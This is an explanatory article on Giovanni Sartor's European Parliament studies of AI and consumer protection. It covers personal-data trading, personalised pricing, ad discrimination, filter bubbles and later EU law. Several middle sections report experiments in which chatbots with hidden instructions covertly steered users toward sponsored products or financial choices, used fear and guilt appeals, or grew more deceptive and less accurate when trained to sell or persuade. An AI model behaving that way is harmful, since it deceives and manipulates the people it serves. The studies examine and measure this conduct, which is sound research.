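# Giovanni Sartor's European Parliament studies on AI and consumer protection

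## What did Sartor write for the European Parliament, and why?

Giovanni Sartor is an Italian legal scholar who works on law and artificial intelligence (AI) at the European University Institute in Florence and the University of Bologna. In 2019 and 2020 he wrote two papers on AI and consumers for the European Parliament's Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection, known as IMCO. By then online businesses had for years been recording what people read, clicked and bought, training software on the records, and using the predictions to choose which advertisement or offer each person saw. Much of EU consumer law predates these practices. Sartor's task was to work out which existing rules apply to them and what lawmakers might change.

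Sartor's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is a briefing of about nine pages that names five consumer issues. His *New aspects and challenges in consumer protection* (2020) is a study of about 44 pages, with thirteen chapters and twelve recommendations lettered a to l.

Parliament's policy departments supply its committees with research, some of it by their own staff and some by outside experts. The department for economic, scientific and quality of life policies commissioned both papers at IMCO's request. The opinions are Sartor's own, and each paper carries a disclaimer that they do not necessarily represent Parliament's official position. Readers have sometimes overlooked this. SCL (2020), a British society for technology lawyers, reported the study as the committee's own work under the headline *European Parliament committee says use of consumer's personal information can cross the line...*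 In the Brussels press, Agence Europe had made a similar mistake with an earlier Sartor paper. Its headline, *European Parliament's research service supports e-commerce directive liability exemption*, attributed his advice to the research service, which is separate from the policy departments.

Four EU laws carried most of the weight in this field in 2020:

- The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in application since 2018, allows a business to process personal data only on a recognised legal ground, such as consent, and gives people rights against profiling, the automated use of their data to infer or predict things about them.
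- The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans misleading and aggressive selling.
- The Consumer Rights Directive of 2011 fixes what a trader (a business that sells to consumers) must disclose before a sale, and gives online buyers fourteen days to withdraw from most contracts.
- The e-Commerce Directive of 2000 shields hosting services from liability for their users' illegal content, provided that they do not know of it or remove it promptly once they do.

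### The 2019 briefing

Sartor began the briefing by limiting its scope. He distinguished narrow AI, which carries out single tasks, from artificial general intelligence, which would match or exceed most human cognitive skills. He took the risks of general AI seriously, citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, but judged that its creation "lies decades ahead" and that policymakers could not usefully address it yet. That timescale now looks far too long. Matemáticas y sus fronteras (December 2026) reported in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* that in December 2026 Anthropic posted a paper, signed by its general-purpose model Claude, that settles a decades-old question in mathematics. Some legislators also no longer consider the subject premature. Reason (November 2026), in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize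 Today's AI...*, described a bill before the US Congress that would outlaw superintelligent systems.

After dealing with general AI, Sartor used most of the briefing to list consumers' interests and issues for lawmakers. The interests include lawful handling of personal data, fair treatment by algorithms, an explanation of decisions that affect consumers, and freedom from manipulation. He added an indirect interest in competition, because a company with exclusive control over data can deprive people of alternatives. The five issues for lawmakers follow from these interests: individual prices, targeted advertising and nudging, discrimination in who receives an advertisement, the option to turn personalisation off, and public support for AI tools that work for consumers.

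Sartor's method was to take a practice and ask which body of law might apply to it. For example, consumer law might apply to individual prices if the pricing is unfair or relies on aggressive or misleading advertising. The GDPR might apply if a price counts as an automated decision, or if the consumer's rights outweigh the seller's interest in processing the data. Competition law might apply if only some sellers hold the data needed for such pricing. Sartor did not choose among these options, and across the briefing he asked for clarification more often than he provided it.

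### What the 2020 study added

The study came fifteen months later. Sartor wrote it with the Digital Services Act in view, a new law on the duties and liability of online intermediaries that EU institutions were then preparing. The study concentrates on companies, while the briefing had also touched on government surveillance, including the American PRISM programme and China's social credit system. The study's first seven recommendations concern how traders track, profile and persuade consumers and how they set prices. Recommendation h concerns AI tools for consumers, and the last four concern platforms' responsibility for what their users post.

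Like the briefing, the study is legal and conceptual analysis. Sartor ran no survey or experiment, and all six figures come from elsewhere: three from *The Economist*, one each from the research group Cracked Labs and the firm Cambridge Consultants, and one from the website of Claudette, a program for finding unfair contract terms that he helped to develop. So when Sartor wrote that AI systems "may come to know" a consumer's reserve price, the highest price that person would pay, he was describing a capability. He did not try to find out how many traders have it or how many use it.

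The most substantial new argument concerns the legal status of personal data. Many online services charge no money and earn their revenue from advertising targeted using their users' data. Sartor saw two ways the law could properly handle this arrangement, and thought the EU would have to choose between them or at least balance them.

One option is to treat personal data as property that people can trade. Consumers would then knowingly exchange their data for services or money, and the law would guard against abusive bargains and ensure that consumers received some of the profit. Sartor thought this arguably better than the existing situation, in which companies took the data for nothing or in return for a service that cost them almost nothing to provide to one more user. He imagined organisations bargaining for many consumers at once, but noted that they might have to collect and copy the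 data again, which would create new privacy risks.

The alternative is to treat personal data as inalienable. A trader could then collect only what it needs for a service the consumer wants for its own sake, or for a goal the consumer shares, such as medical research. It could not offer a discount, coupon or lottery ticket in return for data, or put up a "tracking wall", which makes people accept tracking before they can use a service.

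EU law seemed to point both ways. A 2019 directive on digital content, and an amendment to the Consumer Rights Directive from the same year, extended consumer rights to contracts in which people provide personal data instead of paying. That looks like recognition of a trade. On the other side, recital 43 of the GDPR contains a presumption that consent is not free when a company makes a service depend on consent to processing that the service does not require. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the authority that advises EU institutions on privacy, had objected in 2018 to putting payment in data beside payment in money. (The study at one point has the Supervisor holding the opposite view. A "not" has dropped out of the sentence, as the criticism reported a few lines later makes plain. There are other slips of this kind: the duty to consult a data protection authority before risky processing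 is in Article 36 of the GDPR, and the study places it in Article 35.)

Sartor proposed reconciling the texts by reading the consumer directives as not overriding the GDPR. If a person's consent fails the GDPR's tests, the processing is unlawful whatever the contract's terms, but the person keeps the ordinary rights of a consumer, such as the right to a service that works. On this reading, the directives protect people who have handed over data without approving of the exchange. The digital content directive supports him more strongly than he noticed. Under its Article 3(8), data protection law prevails in any conflict, and its recital 24 rules out treating personal data as a commodity. The clash of principle is therefore narrower than the study makes it appear, but there is still a practical dispute over whether a company may turn away people who refuse tracking. On that question, Sartor's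 recommendation a favours treating data as inalienable, although elsewhere in the study he only calls for guidance.

The study's other large addition is three chapters on platform liability. They have no counterpart in the briefing, but the subject was not new to Sartor.

### Where the arguments came from

A footnote at the start of the recommendations cites a single source for them, the final report of the ARTSY project (short for "artificial intelligence systems and consumer law and policy"). Sartor was one of the report's six authors. According to the ARTSY Project's *Consumer Law in the Age of AI*, the European University Institute hosted the project, with support from the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center.

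Jabłonowska, Kuziemski and colleagues (2018), in *Consumer law and artificial intelligence*, documented how businesses were using AI in seven sectors, including finance, retail, healthcare and legal services. For each sector they recorded what businesses gained, what consumers might gain or lose, and how the practice affected third parties. They then analysed the same material by type of use, such as automated decisions or advertising. They ended with twenty-five research questions rather than a programme of legislation, because they wanted the law to respond case by case, based on evidence about particular practices. Their survey of market practice in 2018 therefore provides some of the empirical groundwork that the 2020 study lacks.

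A shorter companion paper is closer still to what Sartor told Parliament. In *Before machines consume the consumers*, Palka, Jabłonowska and colleagues (2018) warned of undue influence through personalised selling and of exclusion through pricing and the delivery of advertisements. They wanted lawmakers to revisit the concept of an unfair commercial practice, and they thought civil society would have to fight for AI that empowers consumers because business would not provide it. All of this reappears in the 2020 recommendations. The same authors also advised against rushing to political conclusions, and some of that caution remains in the study. Sartor headed each of the twelve recommendations with a question, and in some of his answers he only asked lawmakers to specify or consider something. In recommendation b, for instance, he called for a list of grounds on which traders may not vary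 prices but did not draw it up.

The footnote covers the whole chapter, but the recommendations on liability have a closer precedent in Sartor (2017), *Providers Liability*. In that study for IMCO, he examined when an online intermediary should be liable for its users' unlawful acts, known as secondary liability. He first set out the arguments for it. Victims often cannot find the user who harmed them, or the user has no money, whereas the platform is usually a business that can pay. Liability also gives platforms a reason to prevent illegal conduct, and it seems fair for a company to cover harm from an activity it profits from.

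But liability for users' content could cripple useful services, especially free ones with little income, and lead to collateral censorship. A platform that fears punishment for what its users post will tend to remove lawful posts along with unlawful ones, because it can be punished for leaving a post up but suffers little of the harm from taking one down. Sartor considered this the most serious objection and expected the effect to be worst where the law is uncertain and the sanctions are high. He concluded that the EU should keep the exemption from liability and extend it to search engines and to "active" intermediaries that organise or moderate content. An intermediary would lose the exemption if its own breach of a duty of care had facilitated the illegal act.

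Recommendations i and j of the 2020 study repeat those conclusions almost unchanged. Sartor added that if good AI detection software is available, a platform that doesn't use it may be failing to take reasonable care, so the duty grows as the technology improves.

### What can be shown about influence

Parliament adopted a resolution on automated decision-making by a show of hands on 12 February 2020, according to Agence Europe's *Parliament validates its position on artificial intelligence by deleting reference to data protection* (2020). IMCO had drafted it. As summarised in the European Parliament's *Resolution on automated decision-making processes*, members wanted consumers to know how an automated decision-making system works and how to reach a human with the power to correct it. They also asked the European Commission, which proposes EU legislation, for a scheme to assess the risks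 of AI.

The 2020 study appeared two months too late to play any part in this. The briefing was available and covers overlapping subjects, but the committee did not list it among its sources. The preamble to the *Motion for a resolution on automated decision-making processes* (2020), by De Sutter, then chair of IMCO, refers to Parliament's earlier resolutions and to papers by the Commission and its expert groups. The motion comes closest to Sartor on personalised prices, but its obvious source there is an EU disclosure rule, enacted in November 2019, that De Sutter asked the Commission to monitor.

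The Commission proposed the Digital Services Act on 15 December 2020, eight months after Sartor's study. *Digital Services Act & Digital Markets Act* (Kaiser and Ratcliff, 2022) lists nine pieces of expert work that the policy department commissioned for IMCO on that law and its companion on competition. Six date from May and June 2020, including one on AI in e-commerce, but Sartor's study is not listed. This is unlikely to be an oversight, because Ratcliff was one of the two administrators responsible for the study. Committee members may still have used it, since the list is a selection and gives no criteria. Kaiser and Ratcliff also report that the Commission took up much of what IMCO had proposed in its own report, so an adviser's ideas could reach the Commission through the committee. It is unclear whether any of Sartor's did, and similarities between his study and the proposal cannot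 settle the question, because many people advocated duties of care for platforms and limits on tracking in 2020.

Academic use is easier to document, though modest. In *Challenges of consumer protection regarding artificial intelligence*, Stefán (2021) called the 2020 study one of two important studies on the subject, along with one from the OECD, and relied on the briefing to explain price discrimination and nudging. *AI and consumer protection*, a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook, cites the ARTSY report, part of the research behind the papers, in its first footnote.

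## How does AI put consumers at a disadvantage, according to the studies?

Sartor argued in the 2020 study that the way online services came to make money had undone much of the internet's advantage for consumers. Around 2000, many people had expected the internet to strengthen consumers by letting them compare prices worldwide and read other buyers' reviews.

Economists call a free service funded by advertising a two-sided market, because it has to satisfy both its users and its advertisers. Advertisers want the attention of the people most likely to buy. The service therefore has reason to keep users on its pages and to record what they do there, down to each link they click and each character they type. Large services collect the most data, so a company that dominates a service tends to dominate the data too.

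Software trained on consumer data finds correlations between what a company knows about people and how they responded to earlier advertisements. It then shows each person the messages that worked on similar people, records the response and adjusts. Sartor compared this to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Sellers already know their products better than buyers do, and with such a system they may also know far more about buyers than buyers know about them.

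### The learning loop

Sartor called these systems "amoral" rather than immoral because they are designed to increase sales without accounting for harm to the buyer. An advertisement may work because the product suits the person, or because the person is anxious, gullible or addicted, and the system records the same success either way. It can therefore target a person's weaknesses without anyone having intended it. In the briefing, Sartor gave the example of a system that sends a gambling site's posts to an addicted gambler because it has learned that such messages sell.

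Meta has since published a detailed account of one such loop, *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025). It describes a language model that suggests wording to advertisers. The researchers collected pairs of past advertisements that differed only in their text and marked the one with more clicks as the better. They trained a second model on these pairs to score new text, then trained the first model to earn high scores. The formula they maximised combines the text's predicted appeal with penalties for length and for departing too far from the original model. It does not account for whether people who click are later glad they did, so any check on harm has to come from elsewhere.

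In a ten-week test on 34,849 American advertisers in early 2024, those given the new model had click-through rates 6.7% higher than those given a model trained to imitate good advertisements. This is a real gain on a very large platform, but it is limited for Sartor's purposes because the model learned what works on the public as a whole, advertisers could ignore its suggestions, and more clicks don't necessarily lead to more purchases.

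In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used simulated shoppers to test whether such training makes selling less honest. Two small language models, Llama and Qwen, wrote sales pitches for electronic goods. Another model played twenty shoppers with different personalities and chose between the pitches, and the researchers retrained the two models on the winning pitches. The abstract pairs a 6.3% rise in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures appear to come from two different training methods. Under the method that produced the 14.0% figure, Llama won about 56% of contests against its untrained version, and the share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. Under the other method, Qwen's misrepresentation rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, while its sales hardly improved. Deception thus increased with training, but it stayed rare and did not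 rise in proportion to sales.

One example from outside the laboratory is *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd* (2026), a Court of Appeal case about an English problem gambler who received targeted marketing from the company behind Sky Betting and Gaming between 2017 and 2019. Decision Marketing's *High Court rules against ‘parasitic’ online ad profiling* reports that the company used models to predict which customers would respond to encouragement, and that some models flagged unusually active customers so that it could improve its offers to them. The man received more marketing because he gambled heavily. He won in the High Court, but in April 2026 the Court of Appeal set that judgment aside and sent the case back, partly because the judge had been wrong to treat the profiling as necessarily unlawful. The case is good evidence that a betting company profiled and marketed to a problem gambler, though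 whether it broke the law in doing so remains open.

A company may not need a profile to find a person's weakness, because a search can reveal it. Sartor described early online advertising, which matched the page a person was reading or the search they had just made, as innocuous. But in *ASA upholds complaint over betting affiliate ad targeting self-exclusion search*, Evans (2026) reports that the British advertising regulator upheld a complaint against Optival over concerns that a paid search advertisement targeted people seeking self-exclusion, the process by which gamblers bar themselves from betting.

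### Manipulation by personalised messages

Sartor thought algorithms could learn to exploit many known biases. For example, a short deadline plays on the fear of missing out, and an inflated "original" price makes a discount look generous. Sellers could also infer personality from online behaviour, or emotion from faces and voices, and choose the message to match. His argument is that AI can change what people choose without their noticing, and that personal data makes it much better at doing so. Recent experiments support the first claim far more strongly than the second.

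*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tests the first claim most closely. The researchers asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500 titles, using either a search page or a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models. They had secretly made a random fifth of the books "sponsored". When the search page listed sponsored books first, 22.4% of people chose one, about what chance would produce. When a chatbot put them first but described them neutrally, the share was only slightly higher, at 26.8%. It rose to 61.2% when the researchers told the chatbot to persuade, and only 22% of the people who used that chatbot reported noticing any bias.

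With a "Sponsored" label and an advance warning, the rate fell only to 55.5%, a drop that could be due to chance. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) cites research in which people often overlooked personalised advertisements inside chatbot answers, but trusted the chatbot less when it disclosed them.

Salvi and colleagues also tested whether people valued the book they had chosen by offering them a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no reliable difference between the groups. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points among people whom the chatbot had tried to persuade. Salvi and colleagues concluded that the chatbot had genuinely convinced people. This is a fair reading and counts against the idea that people readily regret such choices. But the books came from readers' lists of the best of the decade,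 so persuading people to choose one over another could do little harm compared with persuading them to take out an expensive loan.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind experiment that tested the model Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In the financial task, people divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, then decided whether to stake a small bonus on their choice. Some first talked to a model that had a hidden instruction to favour one fund, while others read cards with a similar slant. More people changed their minds and staked their bonus after talking to the model than after reading the cards.

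In the health task, where people chose between two invented food supplements, the effects were weaker and mixed. The model was no better than the cards at getting people to spend money. One version, which had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, was worse than the cards at strengthening a preference people already held. Akbulut and colleagues also counted manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear and guilt, in the conversations about public policy. These appeared in 30.3% of replies when the researchers asked for them and in 8.8% when they did not, but using them more often did not reliably make the model more successful. Sartor's emphasis on psychological weak points may therefore be misplaced, at least for conversational AI.

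The largest study of the second claim, about personal data, had similar results. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue with 76,977 British adults about political issues. Some models received personal information, such as the person's existing opinion and reasons for it, or had been trained on that information along with details such as age and party. Personalisation added 0.43 percentage points to the shift in opinion, and no single method of personalisation added more than one point. Instructing the models to supply facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with a basic prompt. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate, which is a different danger from the one Sartor described.

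Other experiments give Sartor more support. According to *Tailored to you* (2026), a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues found that messages matched to people's psychological profiles had significantly more influence than generic ones, including on how much people were willing to pay. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) reports that personalised appeals raised more for charity than generic ones in one of two experiments. In both experiments, appeals personalised for the wrong sort of person did worse than correctly personalised and generic ones, so a seller with an inaccurate profile of a consumer may do better with a generic message.

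Overall, personalised wording sometimes helped, but only a little. These results do not fully test Sartor's claim, because the models in the British experiments did not have years of browsing and purchase records. The experiments also did not test using data to decide whom to approach and when, which is what mattered in the gambling case.

Sartor treated the Cambridge Analytica affair as clear proof that the same methods work in politics. The British consultancy had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users, by Facebook's estimate, through a personality quiz app, and it advertised that it could target voters by character. The affair exposed a serious misuse of data, but it is weak evidence that the targeting persuaded voters. Britain's Information Commissioner reported in October 2020, six months after the study, that the company had mostly used common techniques and that some of its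 own staff had doubted their accuracy. The small effect that Hackenburg and colleagues found is another reason for doubt.

### Personalised pricing

A seller that studies how similar people responded to offers, and perhaps experiments with them, may work out each consumer's reserve price, the most that person would pay. Sartor expected that if sellers then charged that price, consumers would lose their surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to them and what they pay. He also expected markets to become less efficient because, he wrote, citing the economist Joseph Stiglitz, their efficiency depends on the absence of price discrimination.

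A small example supports the claim about surplus and counts against the claim about efficiency. Suppose a product costs €40 to supply, only one company sells it, and three buyers would pay up to €50, €80 and €110. If the company must charge everyone the same price, it does best at €80, where two people buy and it makes a profit of €80. (It would make €30 at a price of €50, and €70 at a price of €110.) The buyer willing to pay €110 gains €30 of surplus, the buyer willing to pay €80 gains none, and the buyer willing to pay €50 goes without, although €50 is more than the product costs to supply.

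If the seller instead charges each buyer their reserve price, all three buy and the profit rises to €120. Consumers get no surplus, as Sartor feared, but the total value rises from €110 to €120 because the first buyer now gets the product.

| Pricing | Profit | Consumer surplus | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single price of €80 | €80 | €30 | €110 |
| Individual prices | €120 | €0 | €120 |
| Individual prices, first buyer mistaken | €120 | −€20 | €100 |

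In the last row, the first buyer is still willing to pay €50 but has misjudged the product, which is really worth only €30 to them. They lose €20 on the purchase, and the seller has spent €40 supplying something worth €30. Total value falls to €100, less than under the single price. The legal scholar Oren Bar-Gill, whom Sartor cited on consumers' misperceptions, makes this point. A system that estimates what people will pay does not distinguish a strong preference from a mistake. Matz and colleagues found that tailored messages can raise what people are willing to pay, so a seller might even create the mistake and then charge a higher price because of it.

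Competition also matters, because if rivals pushed the price down to €40, all three people would buy and the whole €120 would go to them. Individual prices could not increase that total and could only move money from buyers to sellers. Sartor's efficiency claim is therefore weakest where a single seller dominates, the situation he describes elsewhere in the study.

When Sartor wrote, there was little evidence that sellers actually charged individual prices. For the European Commission's *Consumer market study on online market segmentation through personalised pricing/offers in the European Union* (2018), researchers posed as shoppers on 160 websites in eight member states. They found no consistent or systematic personalised pricing. Prices for the same product differed in about 6% of comparisons, and the median difference was under 1.6%. Changing the order in which products were listed was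 much more common, and about three in five sites did it.

The tools have since become easier to buy. In January 2025 staff of the US Federal Trade Commission reported that pricing firms with at least 250 business clients could adjust prices using data such as a shopper's location and browsing history. This again shows only what sellers could do. The best-known recent test of what they actually do is *Same Cart, Different Price* (2025), for which Groundwork Collaborative and Consumer Reports had 437 volunteers look up the same groceries at the same shops at the same time on Instacart, an American grocery delivery service. About three quarters of the items appeared at more than one price, and the highest price was up to 23% above the lowest. Instacart replied that it varied prices at random and did not use personal data, and it ended the tests later in the month the study was published. If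 that is correct, the prices were not personalised, but a seller could still learn from such tests how much more people will pay.

### Discrimination in who sees an advertisement

People can also lose out by never seeing an offer. In the briefing, Sartor described job advertisements that reach mostly men, although no employer asked for this. A system that maximises responses shows an advertisement to people who resemble those who responded before. If past hiring kept women out of a trade, the system will tend to show vacancies in that trade to men. Sartor added in the study that intentional discrimination is rare in consumer uses of AI and that even a biased system can be fairer than the people it replaces.

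Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues had already demonstrated the effect in *Discrimination through optimization* (2019) by buying Facebook advertisements with the same target audience. In the most extreme cases, 90% of the people who saw advertisements for timber industry jobs were men, and 85% of those who saw advertisements for supermarket cashiers were women. Because men and women might differ in their qualifications for these jobs, *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) compared jobs that require the same skills, such as delivery driving for two companies, one with mostly male drivers and the other with mostly female. Facebook still showed the advertisements to different proportions of men and women. LinkedIn did not, so a platform can evidently deliver job advertisements without this skew.

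European equality bodies have reached similar conclusions. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta had discriminated by sex in how it showed job advertisements to Dutch Facebook users. In October 2025 France's Defender of Rights found indirect discrimination, a finding Meta disputed. Neither decision is binding, but both bodies treated Meta as responsible for a pattern that no advertiser had requested. The evidence for this harm matches the mechanism Sartor describes more closely than the evidence for the other three.

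### Filter bubbles and polarisation

The last harm comes from platforms' need to hold people's attention. Platforms may learn that rumours and anger do this as well as useful information. Sartor expected platforms to show people more of what similar users had enjoyed, which would confirm their opinions and enclose them in a "filter bubble". He thought society would then split into groups that no longer shared the same facts. Earlier writers had predicted that people's own reading choices would cause such a split, whereas Sartor attributed it partly to algorithms.

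The newest large experiment, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues' *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), partly supports Sartor. It assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the algorithm used the platform more, and some of their political opinions became more conservative. Switching it off had no comparable effect, apparently because people kept following the accounts they had found through it. But the algorithm did not measurably increase hostility between supporters of the two parties, and it shifted opinions in one direction, whereas a filter bubble should have pushed the two sides apart.

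A more specific change did affect hostility. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers for ten days during the 2024 US election campaign. Those who saw fewer posts expressing contempt for the other party or for democratic norms felt about two points warmer towards that party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt colder by a similar amount.

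Older experiments on Facebook found weaker effects. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) cut the content that 23,377 users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third for three months around the 2020 election. The users' political attitudes did not measurably change. This is the most direct test of the filter bubble, and the result went against Sartor's suggestion. His other suggestion, that platforms profit from anger and that anger divides people, has more support. However, two points out of 100 is a small effect, and nobody has run such an experiment for years rather than weeks.

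## What limits did the studies propose on tracking, pricing and manipulation, and what became law?

The EU has still not chosen between the two options Sartor presented, which were to let people trade their personal data or to forbid the trade. Since 2020 it has banned a few uses of data even with consent, mainly advertising that draws on sensitive data or targets children. Companies and regulators still disagree about the other uses.

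The GDPR texts that conflicted in 2020 are both still in place. Recital 43 presumes that consent is not freely given when it is a condition of service, but it only guides interpretation. Article 7(4) is binding but weaker, requiring whoever judges the consent to take "utmost account" of such a condition. A company can therefore still argue that its users chose freely. The European Data Protection Supervisor took a stricter view in 2017, comparing the trade in personal data to the market for live human organs, which exists but which the law should not endorse.

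Sartor's way of reconciling the texts is easiest to apply when consent was invalid from the start. If someone signs up for a free music app by agreeing to tracking, and a regulator later finds the consent invalid, the company must stop the tracking and must still repair the app if it doesn't work. It is harder to apply when a person withdraws consent and wants to keep using the app. Recital 40 of the directive leaves this situation to national law, and German law lets the company end the contract if continuing would be unreasonable for it. The consumer can then lose the service for refusing tracking, which recommendation a was supposed to prevent.

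### Pay or consent

Companies started charging a subscription to users who refuse tracking, an arrangement the study mentioned only in passing. The EU Court of Justice allowed for this in July 2023, in a case between Meta and Germany's competition authority about Facebook's use of data from other websites and apps. The judges held that a social network can operate without personalised advertising, and that Meta's commercial interest did not justify such advertising without consent. Users must be free to refuse the tracking without giving up the service, and Meta must offer those who refuse an equivalent version without it, "if necessary for an appropriate fee".

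In November 2023 Meta began asking European users either to consent to personalised advertising or to pay at least €9.99 a month. In April 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national privacy authorities, advised that large platforms offering only these two options would usually fail to obtain valid consent. It said they should consider adding a free option without behavioural advertising. That option is close to Sartor's proposal, in which people who refuse tracking keep their access and see advertisements matched to the page they are reading.

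The European Commission challenged the arrangement under a different law, the Digital Markets Act of 2022, which requires the largest platforms to offer a less personalised but equivalent alternative. In April 2025 it fined Meta €200 million for the months in 2024 when users had only the two options. By then Meta had cut the subscription to €5.99 and added a free version that used less data. In December 2025 the Commission announced that from January 2026 Meta would let users choose between fully personalised advertising and advertising that uses less of their data.

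Recommendation a has been only partly met, even on the largest platforms, because the free alternative reduces personalisation without ending it. The Digital Markets Act does not cover newspapers and smaller websites, so whether they may charge people who refuse tracking still depends on the GDPR's test of free consent.

A fee for refusing also works much like the discount that Sartor's stricter model would exclude. If the fee is €5.99 a month, a user saves that amount by consenting. This is hard to distinguish economically from a sale of data, although the Court did not describe it as one.

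### Refusing tracking and knowing about it

Three laws passed after the study supply many of the rules now in force. The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, governs online platforms, which are services that publish what their users post or offer for sale. The AI Act of 2024 bans a short list of AI practices. The Representative Actions Directive of 2020 lets consumer organisations sue on behalf of many people. The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, would add further rules.

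| Recommendation | In force in December 2026 | Proposed in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| a. Option to refuse tracking | GDPR rules on consent and objection; a feed without profiling on very large platforms (Digital Services Act, Article 38) | Ban on manipulative interfaces for all traders (Digital Fairness Act, Article 10) |
| b. Grounds on which prices may not vary | Duty to disclose personalised prices (Consumer Rights Directive, Article 6(1)(ea)) | Ban on harmful profile-based prices for minors and vulnerable consumers (Article 13) |
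| c. Discrimination in advertising | Equality law; no platform advertisements using profiles with sensitive data (Digital Services Act, Article 26(3)) | The same advertising ban for other traders (Article 12) |
| d. Aggressive and misleading practices | Unfair Commercial Practices Directive; Digital Services Act, Articles 25 and 28(2); AI Act, Article 5 | Blacklist of dark patterns (Article 10); ban on profile-based advertising to minors (Article 12) |
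| e. Right to contest decisions | GDPR, Article 22, as the Court read it in 2023 and 2025 | No change to Article 22 |
| f. Information about tracking and advertising | Labels and main targeting criteria (Digital Services Act, Article 26); ranking criteria (Article 27) | Clearer labels for influencers' advertising (Article 11) |
| g. Prevention and collective redress | GDPR impact assessments; Representative Actions Directive | Commission fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover |

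Sartor made recommendation a because uncertainty about whether companies may insist on tracking strengthens their bargaining position. He wanted users to have a right to refuse any tracking that a requested service does not need, a standard way to express the refusal, and private settings by default. He also wanted refusing to take no more steps than accepting. French regulators enforced that last point under existing law in January 2022, when they fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million because users could accept cookies with one click but needed several to refuse them. A standard way to refuse is further off, though the Commission proposed in November 2025 that websites should have to respect choices that people set once in their browsers.

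Article 38 of the Digital Services Act applies the same idea to feeds and recommendations, though only on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must offer a version that does not rely on profiling, but it need not be the default. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (September 2026) made the duty stricter. Platforms should present the options equally, without nudging people towards the profiled one, and should stop collecting data to profile someone while that person uses the other option. Otherwise a company could keep building a profile of a user who had switched off the personalised feed.

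Because people may not notice that a company is steering them, Sartor's recommendation f called for consumers to know whether a company tracks them and whether an offer reflects commercial profiling. A 2019 rule requires sellers to disclose the main criteria for ranking search results, and he asked lawmakers to extend it to information that companies send people unasked. (He placed the rule in Article 7(4a) of the Consumer Rights Directive, but it belongs to the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive.) The Digital Services Act largely does this for platforms. Under Article 26, they must label each advertisement, identify who paid for it, and give the main criteria for showing it to a particular user, along with any way to change those criteria. Article 27 requires similar information about recommendations.

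Disclosure may not change much, however. In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a "Sponsored" label and a warning barely made a chatbot less persuasive.

### Prices and discrimination

Sartor accepted that prices may differ when customers bring different costs or risks, but objected to charging people more because they are in need or have misunderstood something. In recommendation b, he therefore called for a list of forbidden grounds rather than a complete ban on personalised pricing. EU law already restricted price differences based on sex, race, nationality or place of residence, but these grounds do not cover desperation or a mistaken belief about the product.

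Sartor also suggested letting people shop anonymously until every term of the deal is settled, which would prevent sellers from basing the price on who the buyer is. No EU law gives consumers this right.

Since May 2022, traders have had to tell consumers before an online sale if they personalised the price through automated decision-making. Parliament and the member states enacted this duty in November 2019, in the same amending directive that Sartor cited on search rankings, but he did not mention the duty. The protection is weak, because a trader that shows a shopper a personalised price of €80 need not disclose that someone else would pay €65, or which data made the difference. The duty also excludes prices that merely follow demand, and random price tests like those Instacart described.

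Recommendation c concerns discrimination in which some people are never shown an offer. Sartor pointed out that this was impossible when advertisements could only address the general public. He added that automated systems may sort people by traits that equality law does not protect. He left open whether consumer law or equality law should deal with this kind of discrimination.

Article 26(3) of the Digital Services Act bars platforms from showing people advertisements based on profiles that use sensitive data, such as health, religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation. According to the EDPB, the ban applies even when the platform has a valid legal basis for processing the data. The EU has adopted the inalienable model for this one use, because users cannot trade the protection away.

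But sex and age are not on the list of sensitive data, so the ban does not cover the best-documented pattern, in which platforms show job advertisements mostly to men or mostly to women. The Dutch and French equality bodies had to rely on equality law instead to find against Meta. The EU's 2004 directive on equal treatment of men and women in goods and services, however, excludes the content of advertising, and it is unclear how far it covers the choice of who sees an advertisement for, say, a loan.

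### Manipulation and automated decisions

On manipulation, Sartor thought the existing law was broad enough to cover AI but too vague to provide guidance. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans "undue influence", which means exploiting a position of power to pressure a consumer in a way that significantly limits informed choice. In Recommendation d, Sartor asks when using information about a person's weaknesses becomes undue influence. The Commission addressed this question in guidance issued in December 2021. One of its examples is a trader that learns a teenager is in a vulnerable mood and times emotional advertisements accordingly. The guidance does not bind courts, but it gives regulators something close to what Sartor requested.

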